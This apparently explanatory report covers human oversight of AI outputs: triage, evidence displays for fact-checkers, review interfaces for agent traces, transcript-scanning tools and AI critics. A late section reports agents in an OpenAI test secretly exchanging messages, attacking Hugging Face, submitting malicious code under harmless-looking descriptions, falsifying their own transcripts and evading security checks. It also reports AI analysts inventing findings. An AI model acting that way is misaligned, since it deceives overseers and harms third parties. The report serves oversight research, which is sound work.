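Radiologists could also see the risk scores. Hernström and colleagues wanted the scores to make readers more suspicious of high-risk images and less likely to raise false alarms on low-risk ones. This relies on people's thresholds changing with how often they expect to find cancer, an effect that harmed detection in Evans and colleagues' study. Showing the scores could have led to rubber-stamping, especially since the instructions for the riskiest 1% or so were to recall the woman unless the finding was obviously false. But radiologists recalled only 38.9% of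 that group, so they were willing to overrule the AI.

These were mostly experienced radiologists in one part of Sweden, using one AI product and one make of mammography machine. A much larger English trial should show whether AI support works elsewhere. According to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026), it will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years.

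At least one radiologist read each examination in MASAI, so the trial does not show that it is safe to leave low-risk items unread. Another trial, of 31,301 women, came closer to testing that. The AI classified about two-thirds of the examinations as low risk, and the AI-supported procedure treated these as normal without a radiologist reading them. Allegretto reported in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that this procedure found 15% more cancers than standard reading but also recalled nearly 15% more women.

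Standard double reading took place in parallel, so the women did not have to rely on the AI, according to a summary published by France's Institut national du cancer. The researchers could therefore look for cancers that radiologists had found in examinations the AI would have left unread. Other organisations could test triage this way, by continuing to review everything for a while and comparing the results. The comparison cannot reveal errors that both procedures miss, which in screening are found only through later follow-up.

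## Showing the reviewer evidence rather than a verdict

When triage sends an item to a person, the review tool can show it alongside source passages, the AI system's reasoning, its confidence, its verdict, or some combination of these. Each affects how much work the check takes, and some also make the reviewer more likely to agree with the AI.

### Linking each claim to a quotation

Jain and colleagues, whose triage experiment sent 280 doubtful sentences to human raters, also tested which display helped those raters most. The experiment's AI fact-checker, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, assisted the raters. It splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, and makes a numbered list of the most relevant quotations from the short extracts the search returns, with links. It then explains whether each claim is accurate, citing the quotations by number, and finally gives a verdict on each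 claim and on the whole sentence.

A separate program accepts the output only if every explanation cites at least one quotation, no quotation is left uncited, and each quotation matches the search results word for word. An invented quotation would fail this check. The program can't check whether a source is trustworthy or whether the quotation supports the claim, so the rater still has to judge both.

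In one sample output, to check the claim that strawberries provide a significant part of the vitamin C a person needs each day, the assistant quotes a daily requirement of 40 mg for adults and a US Department of Agriculture figure of 58.8 mg per 100 grams of strawberries. The rater doesn't have to find these numbers, only compare them and decide whether to trust the sources.

### How each part of a display affects the reviewer

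A reviewer can read and accept a verdict in seconds without checking it. Quotations save the reviewer a search but leave them to draw the conclusion. Reasoning can save more work because it connects the quotations to the claim, but a reviewer who reads it first may interpret the quotations only in ways that fit it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) points out that the reasoning may also misrepresent how the model reached its answer. A confidence figure can suggest which items deserve more time, but it gives the reviewer nothing to check.

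*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people, who could always decline to answer. The researchers chose difficult questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. People with access to the AI almost never declined, even when its answer appeared without their asking. They were right about a third as often as people without AI, yet nearly twice as confident. Rewarding correct answers and penalising wrong ones weakened the effect but did not remove it. Because the advice was always wrong, these experiments cannot measure how much people gain from a verdict that is usually right.

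### Ten groups of raters

Jain and colleagues divided crowd workers into ten groups averaging 72 people each. One group rated sentences without help, and the other nine each saw a different selection from the assistant's output, with a warning that it could be misleading. The results below cover the 280 doubtful sentences, on which the AI's verdict was right 60.5% of the time. "No clear change" means chance could explain the difference from the unassisted group.

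| What the raters saw | Raters' accuracy when the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change | 68.7% (no clear change) |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% (no clear change) | 73.3% |
| Verdict | Better | No clear change | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse | No clear change |
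| Quotations and reasoning | Better | No clear change | No clear change |
| Quotations, reasoning and confidence | Better | No clear change | No clear change |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Worse | 69.8% (no clear change) |
| Quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | Worse | No clear change |
| Two outputs with opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change | 64.9% (no clear change) |

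The figures imply that raters who saw the quotations, reasoning and verdict were right only about 45% of the time when the verdict was wrong. They were about 15 percentage points more accurate than unassisted raters when the AI was right and about 16 points less accurate when it was wrong, so their overall accuracy barely changed. Raters who saw only the search results and quotations were eight points more accurate than unassisted raters when the AI was right and no less accurate when it was wrong.

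Jain and colleagues' suggested explanation is that a web page may contain correct and useful information even when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from it, so a rater who sees only the page can still reach the right one. A rater who also reads the AI's argument and verdict is also exposed to its mistake. But the researchers sorted the sentences by whether the final verdict was right and did not check whether the quotations were, so the experiment doesn't show how well raters cope with misleading quotations.

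Search results alone made no measurable difference, so it seems to matter that the assistant selected the useful passages. The display with opposite verdicts, a simple form of debate, neither helped nor misled raters. It contained twice as much text as the next longest display, and Jain and colleagues think raters may have ignored it. The researchers also had not trained the model to argue both sides.

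The advantage of quotations is less certain than it may appear from the table. Even if none of the nine displays had any effect, the chance that at least one would differ this much from the unassisted group could be nearly one in five. The quotations did significantly better than only two of the other displays, the verdict with confidence and the debate.

The best display depends on how often the AI is right. If the effects in the table stayed the same, showing the reasoning and verdict with the quotations would give higher accuracy than the quotations alone once the AI was right on more than about 74% of items. But above about 76%, the AI alone would be more accurate than a single rater who saw all three, so there would be little reason to ask that rater except to look for rare errors that do great harm. The quotations without the verdict are therefore usually the better choice for items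 uncertain enough to need a person.

### What lies behind the 91.3%

Jain and colleagues report that triage classified 91.3% of all 1,918 sentences correctly when raters were given evidence and 89.3% when they were unassisted. In both cases the AI decided the sentences it was confident about, so the difference comes entirely from the doubtful ones, where the raters' majority vote was right 84.5% of the time with evidence and 71.3% without it.

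These two groups did not work side by side, however. The unassisted ratings came from the first round of the study, while the round with evidence was open to people who had taken part before. The researchers acknowledge that practice may explain some of the higher accuracy. In a third round, they ran assisted and unassisted conditions at the same time:

| Round | What the raters saw | Combined accuracy of AI and raters |
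|---|---|---|
| First | No assistance | 89.3% |
| Follow-up, open to earlier participants | Search results and quotations | 91.3% |
| Third | No assistance | 90.3% |
| Third | Search results and quotations | 90.5% |
| Third | Everything, including verdict and confidence | 88.9% |

In the third round, evidence raised the combined accuracy by only 0.2 points, or about four sentences. Each sentence received fewer ratings in that round, which makes majority votes less reliable, so the fair comparison is between results with and without evidence in the same round. The 91.3% figure holds for the people who took part, but it does not show that evidence added two points.

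### Practice, pay and time

Unassisted individual raters were right on 67.3% of the doubtful sentences in the second round and 74.1% in the third. This made the third-round raters about as accurate as the second-round raters who had seen quotations, and quotations no longer measurably improved their accuracy. The complete display with verdict and confidence now reduced accuracy, from 74.1% to 70.0%. The AI had not improved, so deferring to it did more harm to the accuracy of better raters.

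Practice is the most natural explanation, since many raters had done this task or similar ones before. But the pool of raters changed between rounds, and the researchers did not follow the same individuals. Less capable raters may have dropped out, which would also raise the average. Either way, a display that helps beginners may hinder experienced reviewers, and an organisation that tests its display only at launch could miss the change.

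A separate test offered raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their answers right. Unassisted raters offered the bonus did somewhat better on sentences the AI had got wrong, at 67.1% compared with 61.4% without the offer. But raters who saw the quotations, reasoning and verdict still followed wrong verdicts, even when offered the bonus.

All nine displays also slowed raters down. Raters who saw only search results took longest, presumably because they read through the list. That explanation doesn't fit well with the researchers' other suggestion that these raters may have ignored the list. Quotations also added much time, perhaps because raters followed the links. In the follow-up round, raters with evidence completed about 15 ratings an hour, compared with 25 in the first round without assistance. The first round included easier sentences, so the display does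 not account for the whole difference.

In this experiment, showing evidence made new raters about six points more accurate but slowed them down. That may be worthwhile when errors have serious consequences, but it does not relieve a bottleneck. An employer could use the same hours to collect more unassisted ratings per sentence, and Jain and colleagues did not test which would improve accuracy more. The crowd workers rated a sentence in two or three minutes, so they were probably not tracing every source by hand. A reviewer who would otherwise do that might save time with the same display.

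### Why explanations often fail to help

Most research on AI advice concerns systems that give a verdict and sometimes explain it. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. This is a demanding comparison, because a pair that fails it can still do better than the weaker of the two. According to MIT Sloan, where the researchers work, combinations did better on tasks where people outperform the AI. Triage can create such a task by sending people the items the AI handles poorly.

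Vaccaro and colleagues searched for studies published between January 2020 and June 2023, so most of the experiments predate today's language-model assistants. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), which also predates them, tested explanations by giving people three kinds of task and an AI adviser about as accurate as they were. People and AI together did better than either alone, but explanations did not increase the improvement. They made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

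*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) offers a reason: an explanation helps a person decide well only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer, and most explanations do not. In the strawberry example, a rater can verify the claim from the two quoted amounts, but could not do so from a paragraph about how nutritious berries are, even if it described well what the model had considered. Fok and Weld add that in most tasks no kind of explanation makes verification easy, which limits what better displays can achieve.

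The effort needed to check an explanation also matters. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that earlier experiments mostly used explanations that took about as much effort to check as the task itself, so someone who wanted to avoid that effort would accept the verdict with or without an explanation. They report that explanations can reduce over-reliance without any extra device that forces people to think, and they attribute earlier failures to find this effect to the narrow range of effort tested. If an auditor needs half an hour to recalculate a total and half an hour to follow the AI's account of it, the account saves no time. A link to the one invoice that the AI counted twice might take a minute to check.

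*The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) shows how persuasive an explanation can be when there is little to verify. Researchers at Harvard Business School and elsewhere worked with MIT Solve, which funds social ventures, and had 72 experts and 156 community screeners assess 48 health proposals from its 2024 competition. Each person worked under two of three conditions: no AI, a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, or a recommendation with a written rationale.

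With either form of AI help, screeners were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal. When the AI gave a rationale, they followed it 12 points more often on criteria that depended on opinion, but not significantly more often on factual criteria. Experts were as susceptible as everyone else. Screeners who examined the AI's factual objections more closely, as measured by mouse clicks, overrode them more often, especially when they had a rationale. The closer examination may not have caused the overrides, since screeners who already doubted the AI may have looked harder.

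Reports of how this affected decision quality have changed. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), a later paper on the same experiment, found that both forms of AI help improved on unaided screening and that rationales added no further benefit. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that the newest account finds an improvement only for recommendations without a rationale, and that rationales led screeners to reject more proposals that an independent expert panel would have advanced. The panel's opinion is the standard for judging decisions here, and nobody knows which of the rejected proposals would have succeeded.

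*Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) concludes from this work that the cleanest choice in screening is to withhold rationales altogether. This differs from showing evidence without a verdict, but the experiments behind the two approaches are compatible, because in both a verdict did more damage when persuasive text accompanied it. A bare verdict may improve average decisions if the AI is good, but it gives a reviewer no way to find the cases where it is wrong.

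Some results are more favorable to explanations. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding an explanation raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%, though the estimate is compatible with almost no effect. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice. If an AI adviser is usually right, anything that makes people agree with it more often will also make them more accurate. Digital Health Insights describes a study in which explanations from a language model did not significantly improve physicians' diagnoses but brought their confidence closer to their accuracy. That could help a doctor decide when to ask for a second opinion.

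Dramatic findings against explanations also call for caution. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes how Cohen, Kraus and colleagues revised one such paper. In their study, people recovered from 16.2% of the AI's errors when they saw a fluent explanation and 37.5% when they saw only a confidence figure. They first called this a "persuasion paradox". In an August 2026 revision, they kept both percentages but reported that the differences among the four kinds of support fell just short of statistical significance, and concluded that no single strategy works everywhere.

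### What quoted evidence can hide

In the strawberry example, the assistant also found a source that lists 5 to 50 mg of vitamin C per 100 grams of fresh strawberries. It cites this source to show that strawberries contain the vitamin, but uses only the 58.8 mg figure to judge whether the amount is significant. At 5 mg, 100 grams would provide an eighth of an adult's daily requirement, and at 58.8 mg, nearly one and a half times the requirement. The assistant gives its verdict of "accurate" with 95% confidence and does not mention the conflict. The verdict may still be right, and every quotation is genuine, but a rater who reads only the explanation of the second claim will not learn that the sources disagree.

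That rater could find the other figure further down the screen, but if the assistant had left it out, nothing in the display would have shown that it was missing. The study's instructions count a claim as accurate if no reputable evidence contradicts it, so a search that missed contrary evidence looks the same as one where none existed. The quotations are also usually only a couple of sentences long, so they may leave out an important qualification in the next paragraph of the source. The assistant may also miss a claim when it splits a sentence into separate claims, and the display includes a warning about this.

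What people are shown can change their decisions. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reports an experiment in which 70 people read either product reviews or AI summaries of them. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the original reviews. The chatbots also changed the sentiment of the reviews in about a quarter of cases. The researchers had picked strongly positive or negative reviews, so everyday summaries may have a smaller effect. Still, a reviewer who relies on evidence selected by an AI runs a similar risk of being swayed by how the AI presents it.

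A reviewer may also take a citation as proof without opening it, one of the shortcuts that Mitchell and colleagues describe. A false claim can also come with a convincing explanation. In an experiment with 589 people, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that deceptive AI-generated explanations were more persuasive than honest ones (*Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs*, 2025).

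Even permanently visible evidence cannot help a reviewer who avoids reading it. Infobae's *Los empleados no están cuestionando lo suficiente los consejos de la IA* (2026) describes an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School in which participants acted as loan officers. They often chose not to see why an AI had rated one applicant as riskier than another, although the explanation could have revealed whether race or gender played a part. They skipped it more often when their bonus depended on repayment of the loan. Chan suggests that knowing more might have complicated their decision or made them morally uncomfortable.

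Even visible text may draw attention away from the thing under review. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), eye tracking showed that people given explanations looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they had to decide on. They liked the explanations but did not accept significantly more or fewer of the AI's suggestions. Quotations could have a similar effect if a reviewer checks each one against its claim but never considers whether the whole answer addresses the question.

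Reviewers may not welcome a display that leaves the conclusion to them. Systems called evaluative AI present evidence for and against several possibilities without recommending one. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice* (2025) acknowledges that using such systems takes more mental effort and that decision makers may prefer a simple recommendation. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), some physicians who saw several treatment options were confused and uncomfortable when the options diverged. Twenty-three of the physicians whom the AI told only which treatments to avoid said they would rather be told what to do.

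## Interfaces for checking long agent runs

Jain and colleagues' raters judged one sentence against a few quotations, but someone who returns to an AI agent after an hour may find a hundred steps, any of which could contain a mistake. According to *Analyzing long agent transcripts*, a post about a tool from the AI research organisation Transluce, a single trace can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. A trace of 200,000 tokens has roughly 150,000 words, which would take ten hours to read at 250 words a minute.

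Most agent interfaces therefore summarise the trace, but a summary can hide mistakes in how the agent carried out a step. "Looked up the ticket prices" might describe an agent that found every price or one that guessed some of them. A reviewer who checks every recorded step could still miss problems that don't appear in the trace. For example, an agent may assume that the user wants to visit on a weekday without writing this down, or overlook a website that has the right answer.

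### Errors that users missed in Magentic-UI

Magentic-UI is a Microsoft Research agent that operates a web browser, runs code and works with files. Its interface shows the agent's plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this display and several alternatives in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

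In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time, as someone might when leaving an agent to work in the background. They could correct the agent or try again, so the results below reflect the combined performance of the person and the agent. The results exclude attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults.

| Task | Attempts | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to a restaurant's online cart | 9 | 1 |
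| List all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site | 10 | 5 |
| Calculate a family's saving from annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

In the failed pizza order, the trace recorded that the agent had added three items. The participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two. In most of the failed recipe searches, the agent had not scrolled down to a section whose heading was already on the screen. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent could not find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none got the right answer.

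Participants did not always check further when they noticed a problem. One participant saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website, remarked that this defeated the point, and decided to trust it anyway. Another knew that the agent had found only five of the six tuna recipes and considered that good enough.

That second decision was not necessarily a mistake, because people's idea of a correct result varied and sometimes changed during the task. The aquarium charged different prices on different days, and of the three participants who noticed, one wanted to use the average price, one the highest price and one weekend prices. A review tool cannot determine which of these is right without asking the user.

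### The aquarium task as a trace and as a checklist

The aquarium task asked how much a family of two adults, a five-year-old and a two-year-old would save with annual passes if they visited four times in a year. With invented prices, a shortened trace might contain these steps:

1. Plan to find the daily ticket prices, find the price of annual passes and calculate the difference.
2. Open the ticket page and choose a date. Adults pay $40 and the two-year-old enters free.
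3. Look for the five-year-old's price. None is visible, so estimate $30.
4. Open the membership page. Passes for the family cost $260.
5. Calculate 4 × (2 × $40 + $30) − $260 = $180.
6. Report a saving of $180.

The plan is sensible and the arithmetic is correct. In a real trace, the estimate in step 3 would be one line among many actions and screenshots, and a summary might omit it. The same run looks different as a checklist of what the task required and what the agent assumed:

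| Item | What the checklist shows |
|---|---|
| Requirement: daily price for adults | Met |
| Requirement: daily price for the five-year-old | Not found |
| Requirement: price of annual passes | Met |
| Requirement: difference over four visits | Calculated with an estimated price |
| Assumption | The five-year-old's ticket costs $30 |
| Assumption | The family does not live in Washington State |
| Assumption | Every visit falls on a day with the same prices |

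The agent in the study usually assumed that the family lived outside Washington, and only two of the 12 participants noticed. If residents paid $32 per adult and $20 for the child, the saving would be $76. A parent can say where the family lives in a second once they see the question, but could read the whole trace without thinking to ask it.

A checklist helps only if it identifies the guess as a guess. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wrote their checklist by hand from the agent's own account, so it marked requirements as met when the agent falsely claimed to have met them. If the agent had simply called its $30 estimate "the youth price", the checklist could have confirmed the error.

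### Flowchart, citations or checklist

The second study compared three summaries of finished runs. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The citation format was a short explanation of the answer, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. The specification format was the checklist of requirements and assumptions. Participants could still open the full trace.

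| Summary | Wrong answers recognised | Correct answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 7.1 minutes for wrong answers, 5.3 for correct ones |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 4.9 minutes for wrong answers, 9.6 for correct ones |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 9.0 minutes for wrong answers, 8.2 for correct ones |

The percentages suggest that participants recognised 15 of 23 wrong answers with the specification and nine of 23 with the flowchart. But each format had its own three tasks, so participants may have done better with the specification because its tasks were easier. The times include thinking aloud and writing explanations.

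When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable or logical. A flowchart can encourage this mistake because it shows a sensible sequence of steps but not how well the agent carried them out. Some participants also took the mere presence of evidence as a reason to trust the answer.

The specification had the opposite weakness, in that participants found it hard to connect its separate items to what the agent had done. They opened the full trace eight times with it, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations. On average, participants liked the full Magentic-UI display least, but those who also ranked the displays by how well they supported checking put it first.

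### Faster review without more errors caught

The final interface placed the checklist beside the full trace. Clicking a requirement or assumption scrolled the trace to the relevant text and highlighted part of a screenshot. The interface marked each requirement with a green tick if it was met, a yellow question mark if unknown and a red cross if contradicted.

Twelve new participants each judged four runs with the standard display and four with the new one. Half the answers in each set were wrong. Participants could search the web freely and had about five minutes per task. The counts in the first two rows below follow from the averages Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues published.

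| | Standard display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Overall accuracy | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 4 min 31 s | 3 min 50 s |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Confidence when accepting a correct answer (1 to 7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |

The catch rate was therefore 54% with both displays, and the small gain in accuracy came entirely from two fewer false alarms. The researchers report the differences as Hedges' *g*, which divides a difference between averages by the typical spread of the scores and corrects for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The effect on accuracy was 0.18. People who caught an error did so faster (−0.65), and people who missed one were more confident in their mistake (0.85).

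With the standard display, participants were noticeably less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the correct ones, but with the new interface they were about equally sure of both. If this held generally, an organisation using such an interface could no longer find likely mistakes by asking reviewers which approvals they doubted.

Twelve people are too few to establish most of this. If the 24 judgements of wrong answers are treated as independent, catching 13 is compatible with a true catch rate of about 35% to 72%, so the new interface could have helped or harmed considerably without this being detectable in the study. Reliably detecting a rise from 54% to 70% would take about 140 such judgements per display, or about 70 participants who each saw two wrong answers with each display.

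The 95% confidence interval for the time saving, −1.54 to 0.12, includes zero, so there may be no saving. The interval for confidence in missed errors, 0.01 to 1.88, is the only one of the nine reported that excludes zero. It does so only just, and chance alone could easily produce one such result in nine.

Small studies are better at showing how reviewers miss errors. Participants often checked the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed an error elsewhere. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks may also have reassured them. The checklist also could not show whether the agent had looked in enough places. One participant said they could check particular facts but had to trust that the search was complete.

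Many participants did the task themselves in the browser, which may have narrowed the difference in results between the two displays. Few people would do that in everyday use, since it removes the reason for having an agent. A working product would also need software to write the checklists, and that software's mistakes would add to the agent's.

### How developers oversee coding agents

Participants in these studies spent about an hour with a tool that was new to most of them. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) covers regular use. It draws on interviews in July and August 2025 with 17 developers, 12 of whom used coding agents every day. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

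The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started. Some wrote standing instructions, sometimes with a list of things the agent must never delete, while others used the default settings. They then worked out a plan with the agent and divided the job into small pieces they could test separately. One developer said that when the agent kept misunderstanding, they wrote the crucial piece of code themselves and gave it to the agent as a guide.

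Few developers watched the agent work. They might glance at its reasoning, or suspect trouble when a run took unusually long. Some found it useless to correct an agent that had gone off course, so they stopped it and started again with a new prompt. Dhanorkar and colleagues think these developers could skip monitoring because they assigned small tasks that finished quickly. People who give agents longer jobs may need to watch more closely.

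How carefully developers reviewed the finished code depended on its purpose. One developer read and approved every line of code for a larger system, because colleagues would rely on them to know exactly how it worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Corrections could make review much longer, because the agent might change other parts of the code while fixing one fault, and the developer then had to read it all again after each fix.

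To save effort, many relied on the agent's plan as an account of what it had done. One developer looked at only the plan and the result. In the aquarium example, however, the agent guessed a price even though its plan was fine. Others relied on passing tests, which can only confirm what the tests cover. One said that if the specification and tests fully captured what the product manager or designer wanted, nobody would need to read the code.

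Developers also skimmed function names or the agent's summary of its changes. One asked the agent to draw a diagram of how data moved through a large pull request. Such a diagram can make a missing component obvious, but the agent also wrote the code, so both may contain the same misunderstanding.

Some users trusted the agent on subjects they knew little about because they had no good way to check its work. One released a feature written in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that it looked right. Another gave the same prompt to two agents and was more confident if their answers agreed. Agreement is some evidence that an answer is right, but it is weak evidence if both agents tend to make the same mistake.

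Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. The interviews cannot show how many errors each shortcut lets through. Mitchell and colleagues list some of the same shortcuts, but the two papers share an author, so this is not independent confirmation.

### Searching thousands of traces

An organisation that runs agents thousands of times cannot have people read every trace, even with a good display. Its staff may also have questions they cannot answer from any single trace, such as why the agents keep failing at one kind of task. Researchers have built tools that use language models to search the traces, which they usually call transcripts in this setting.

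The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, developed the transcript-analysis tool Inspect Scout with the company Meridian Labs. Users build "scanners", each of which looks for one thing in every transcript. A scanner may search for a fixed pattern of text or ask a language model a question, such as whether the agent refused the task. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* also lists ready-made scanners for signs that a model has detected it is being tested and for attempts to use unavailable tools.

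The question given to a scanner needs careful wording. In its documentation, Meridian Labs provides a short prompt for checking whether a model appeared to solve a task in a way the user did not intend, but warns that the prompt is too simple for real use. UK AISI advises people to read some transcripts first, break their broad question into specific signs to look for, and then compare the scanner's results with human judgements. For subjective questions, such as whether an output was harmful, it suggests several people may need to label the examples.

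As with triage, checking only the flagged transcripts reveals a scanner's false alarms but not its misses. If a scanner for cheating missed ten cases among 10,000 transcripts, a random sample of 200 would probably contain none of them, so a useful test must include transcripts already known to contain cheating.

Transluce's Docent helps when users do not yet know what to look for. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* explains that a language model first answers a question about each transcript separately, such as whether and why the agent tried to open files that did not exist. A second step groups the answers by cause. Transluce's *Docent Agent* describes repeating this within each group until the categories are specific enough for a developer to act on. The user can inspect the instructions and results at each step.

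In a Transluce example on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page, GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points lower than its predecessor, GPT-5 Codex, on Terminal-Bench, a set of computer tasks. Docent traced the drop to timeouts, which occurred in 49% of the newer model's runs and 29% of the older one's. A developer who knew only the scores might have tried to improve the model's programming ability when the more urgent problem was its speed.

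This example shows that the tool can lead to a useful explanation, but the tool's makers chose the example, and it doesn't show how often the tool catches problems. NIST, the US standards agency, describes practices for transcript review that it helped write with UK AISI and other evaluators, including case studies with Inspect Scout. NIST also advised on Inspect Scout's design, so its support is not an independent test either.

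### How METR's investigators read 70,000 messages

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test found a way to exchange messages, and many went on to attack the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI let three outside investigators study what the agents had done, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They had six days at OpenAI's offices to examine more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 100 hours to read a transcript of two million tokens.

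METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the investigators gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. In each of twelve sweeps, the model read all the transcripts in sections, looking for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or tampering with records. It listed relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the others, went back to some of the transcripts and wrote a report. The investigators then read selected passages themselves. They estimate that the analysis used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided free.

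They also tested whether they had the right transcripts. On their second visit they had about 285, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the attack. They took a random sample of 100 messages and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen messages concerned the attack, and they could trace only three of those to a transcript they had. A more detailed search by OpenAI found six. The investigators therefore had only a minority of the relevant activity, and OpenAI later gave them a much larger collection. When they repeated the test with a new sample, they found the exact action behind 93 of the 100 messages and a likely source for six more.

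This check could reveal missing transcripts, but not mistakes in how the AI analysts interpreted the rest. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. One agent had submitted malicious code with a harmless-looking description, and the analyst's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. Asking another copy of the same model to look again did not correct the account, as it suggested that the first analyst might have overstated the problem.

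An early sweep for deception also missed agents that had falsified parts of their own transcripts to show a command or result different from the real one. After finding examples in follow-up work, the investigators added a sweep for tampering and found at least 96 successful cases. All were small tests and easy to spot, but METR acknowledges that sufficiently skilled tampering might leave no sign in a transcript. A reviewer who needs to be certain what an agent did must therefore compare its transcript with records that the agent cannot alter.

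GPT-5.6 Sol had also made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that it lied in its analysis, but were not confident that they would have noticed. They believe that a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of the AI analysts' errors, but that an investigation of this size would have been impossible in six days without AI help. Human reading time was still a limit. The AI analysts produced well over a thousand pages, and the investigators had little time to read the results of several sweeps, including one on how agents evaded security checks.

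## AI critics that point reviewers to likely errors

METR's investigators told their AI analysts which kinds of behaviour to look for. A critic's task is more open. It reads another model's output and lists whatever seems wrong. The reviewer then confirms or dismisses each comment.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how a critic can save reviewers effort. ChatGPT was asked to write a function that opens files only inside a folder called "/safedir". Its code checked whether the file's path began with that name. The critic quoted this check and pointed out that a folder with a similar name would pass it. A reviewer can confirm this in a minute by trying "/safedir2/notes.txt", but might read the function several times without noticing the problem.

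### The self-critiquing models of 2022

Saunders and colleagues trained language models to write critiques by imitating human-written ones. The same models also wrote the summaries they criticised. In the main experiment, people looked for faults in summaries of stories and articles, either alone or with up to eight model-written critiques that they could adopt with a click.

Reviewers with help from an AI critic found about 50% more faults in roughly the same time. To test whether they were just accepting bad suggestions, the researchers also had people write summaries with a deliberately hidden flaw. Reviewers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without it. The people who wrote these summaries judged 71% of the assisted critiques valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted ones, so the extra catches did not bring many more mistaken complaints.

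Saunders and colleagues also compared how well a model could tell that an answer was flawed with how well it could explain the flaw. Their results suggest that even large models may have relevant knowledge that their critiques leave out, so a reviewer who sees only the critiques cannot use it. The gap between detecting and explaining flaws did not clearly shrink in larger models.

### CriticGPT

In 2024 OpenAI applied the idea to code. It paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had found it in review. The contractors also checked that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, which excluded the bugs that were easiest to catch.

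The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. OpenAI trained a second model to predict these rankings, and trained CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4, to write critiques that the second model scored highly. The planted bugs made the rankings more reliable, because each contractor knew at least one problem that a good critique should mention. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse.

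CriticGPT caught far more planted bugs than contractors who reviewed the same code, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example. For errors that ChatGPT had made by itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those written by people 63% of the time. This figure measures preference rather than the share of errors caught. People had already noticed these errors, so the result is weak evidence about errors that people overlook.

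CriticGPT also invented bugs and made trivial complaints much more often than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but contained more invented ones. McAleese and colleagues therefore added a search step that let them adjust the length, though they did not know which balance between real and invented bugs was best.

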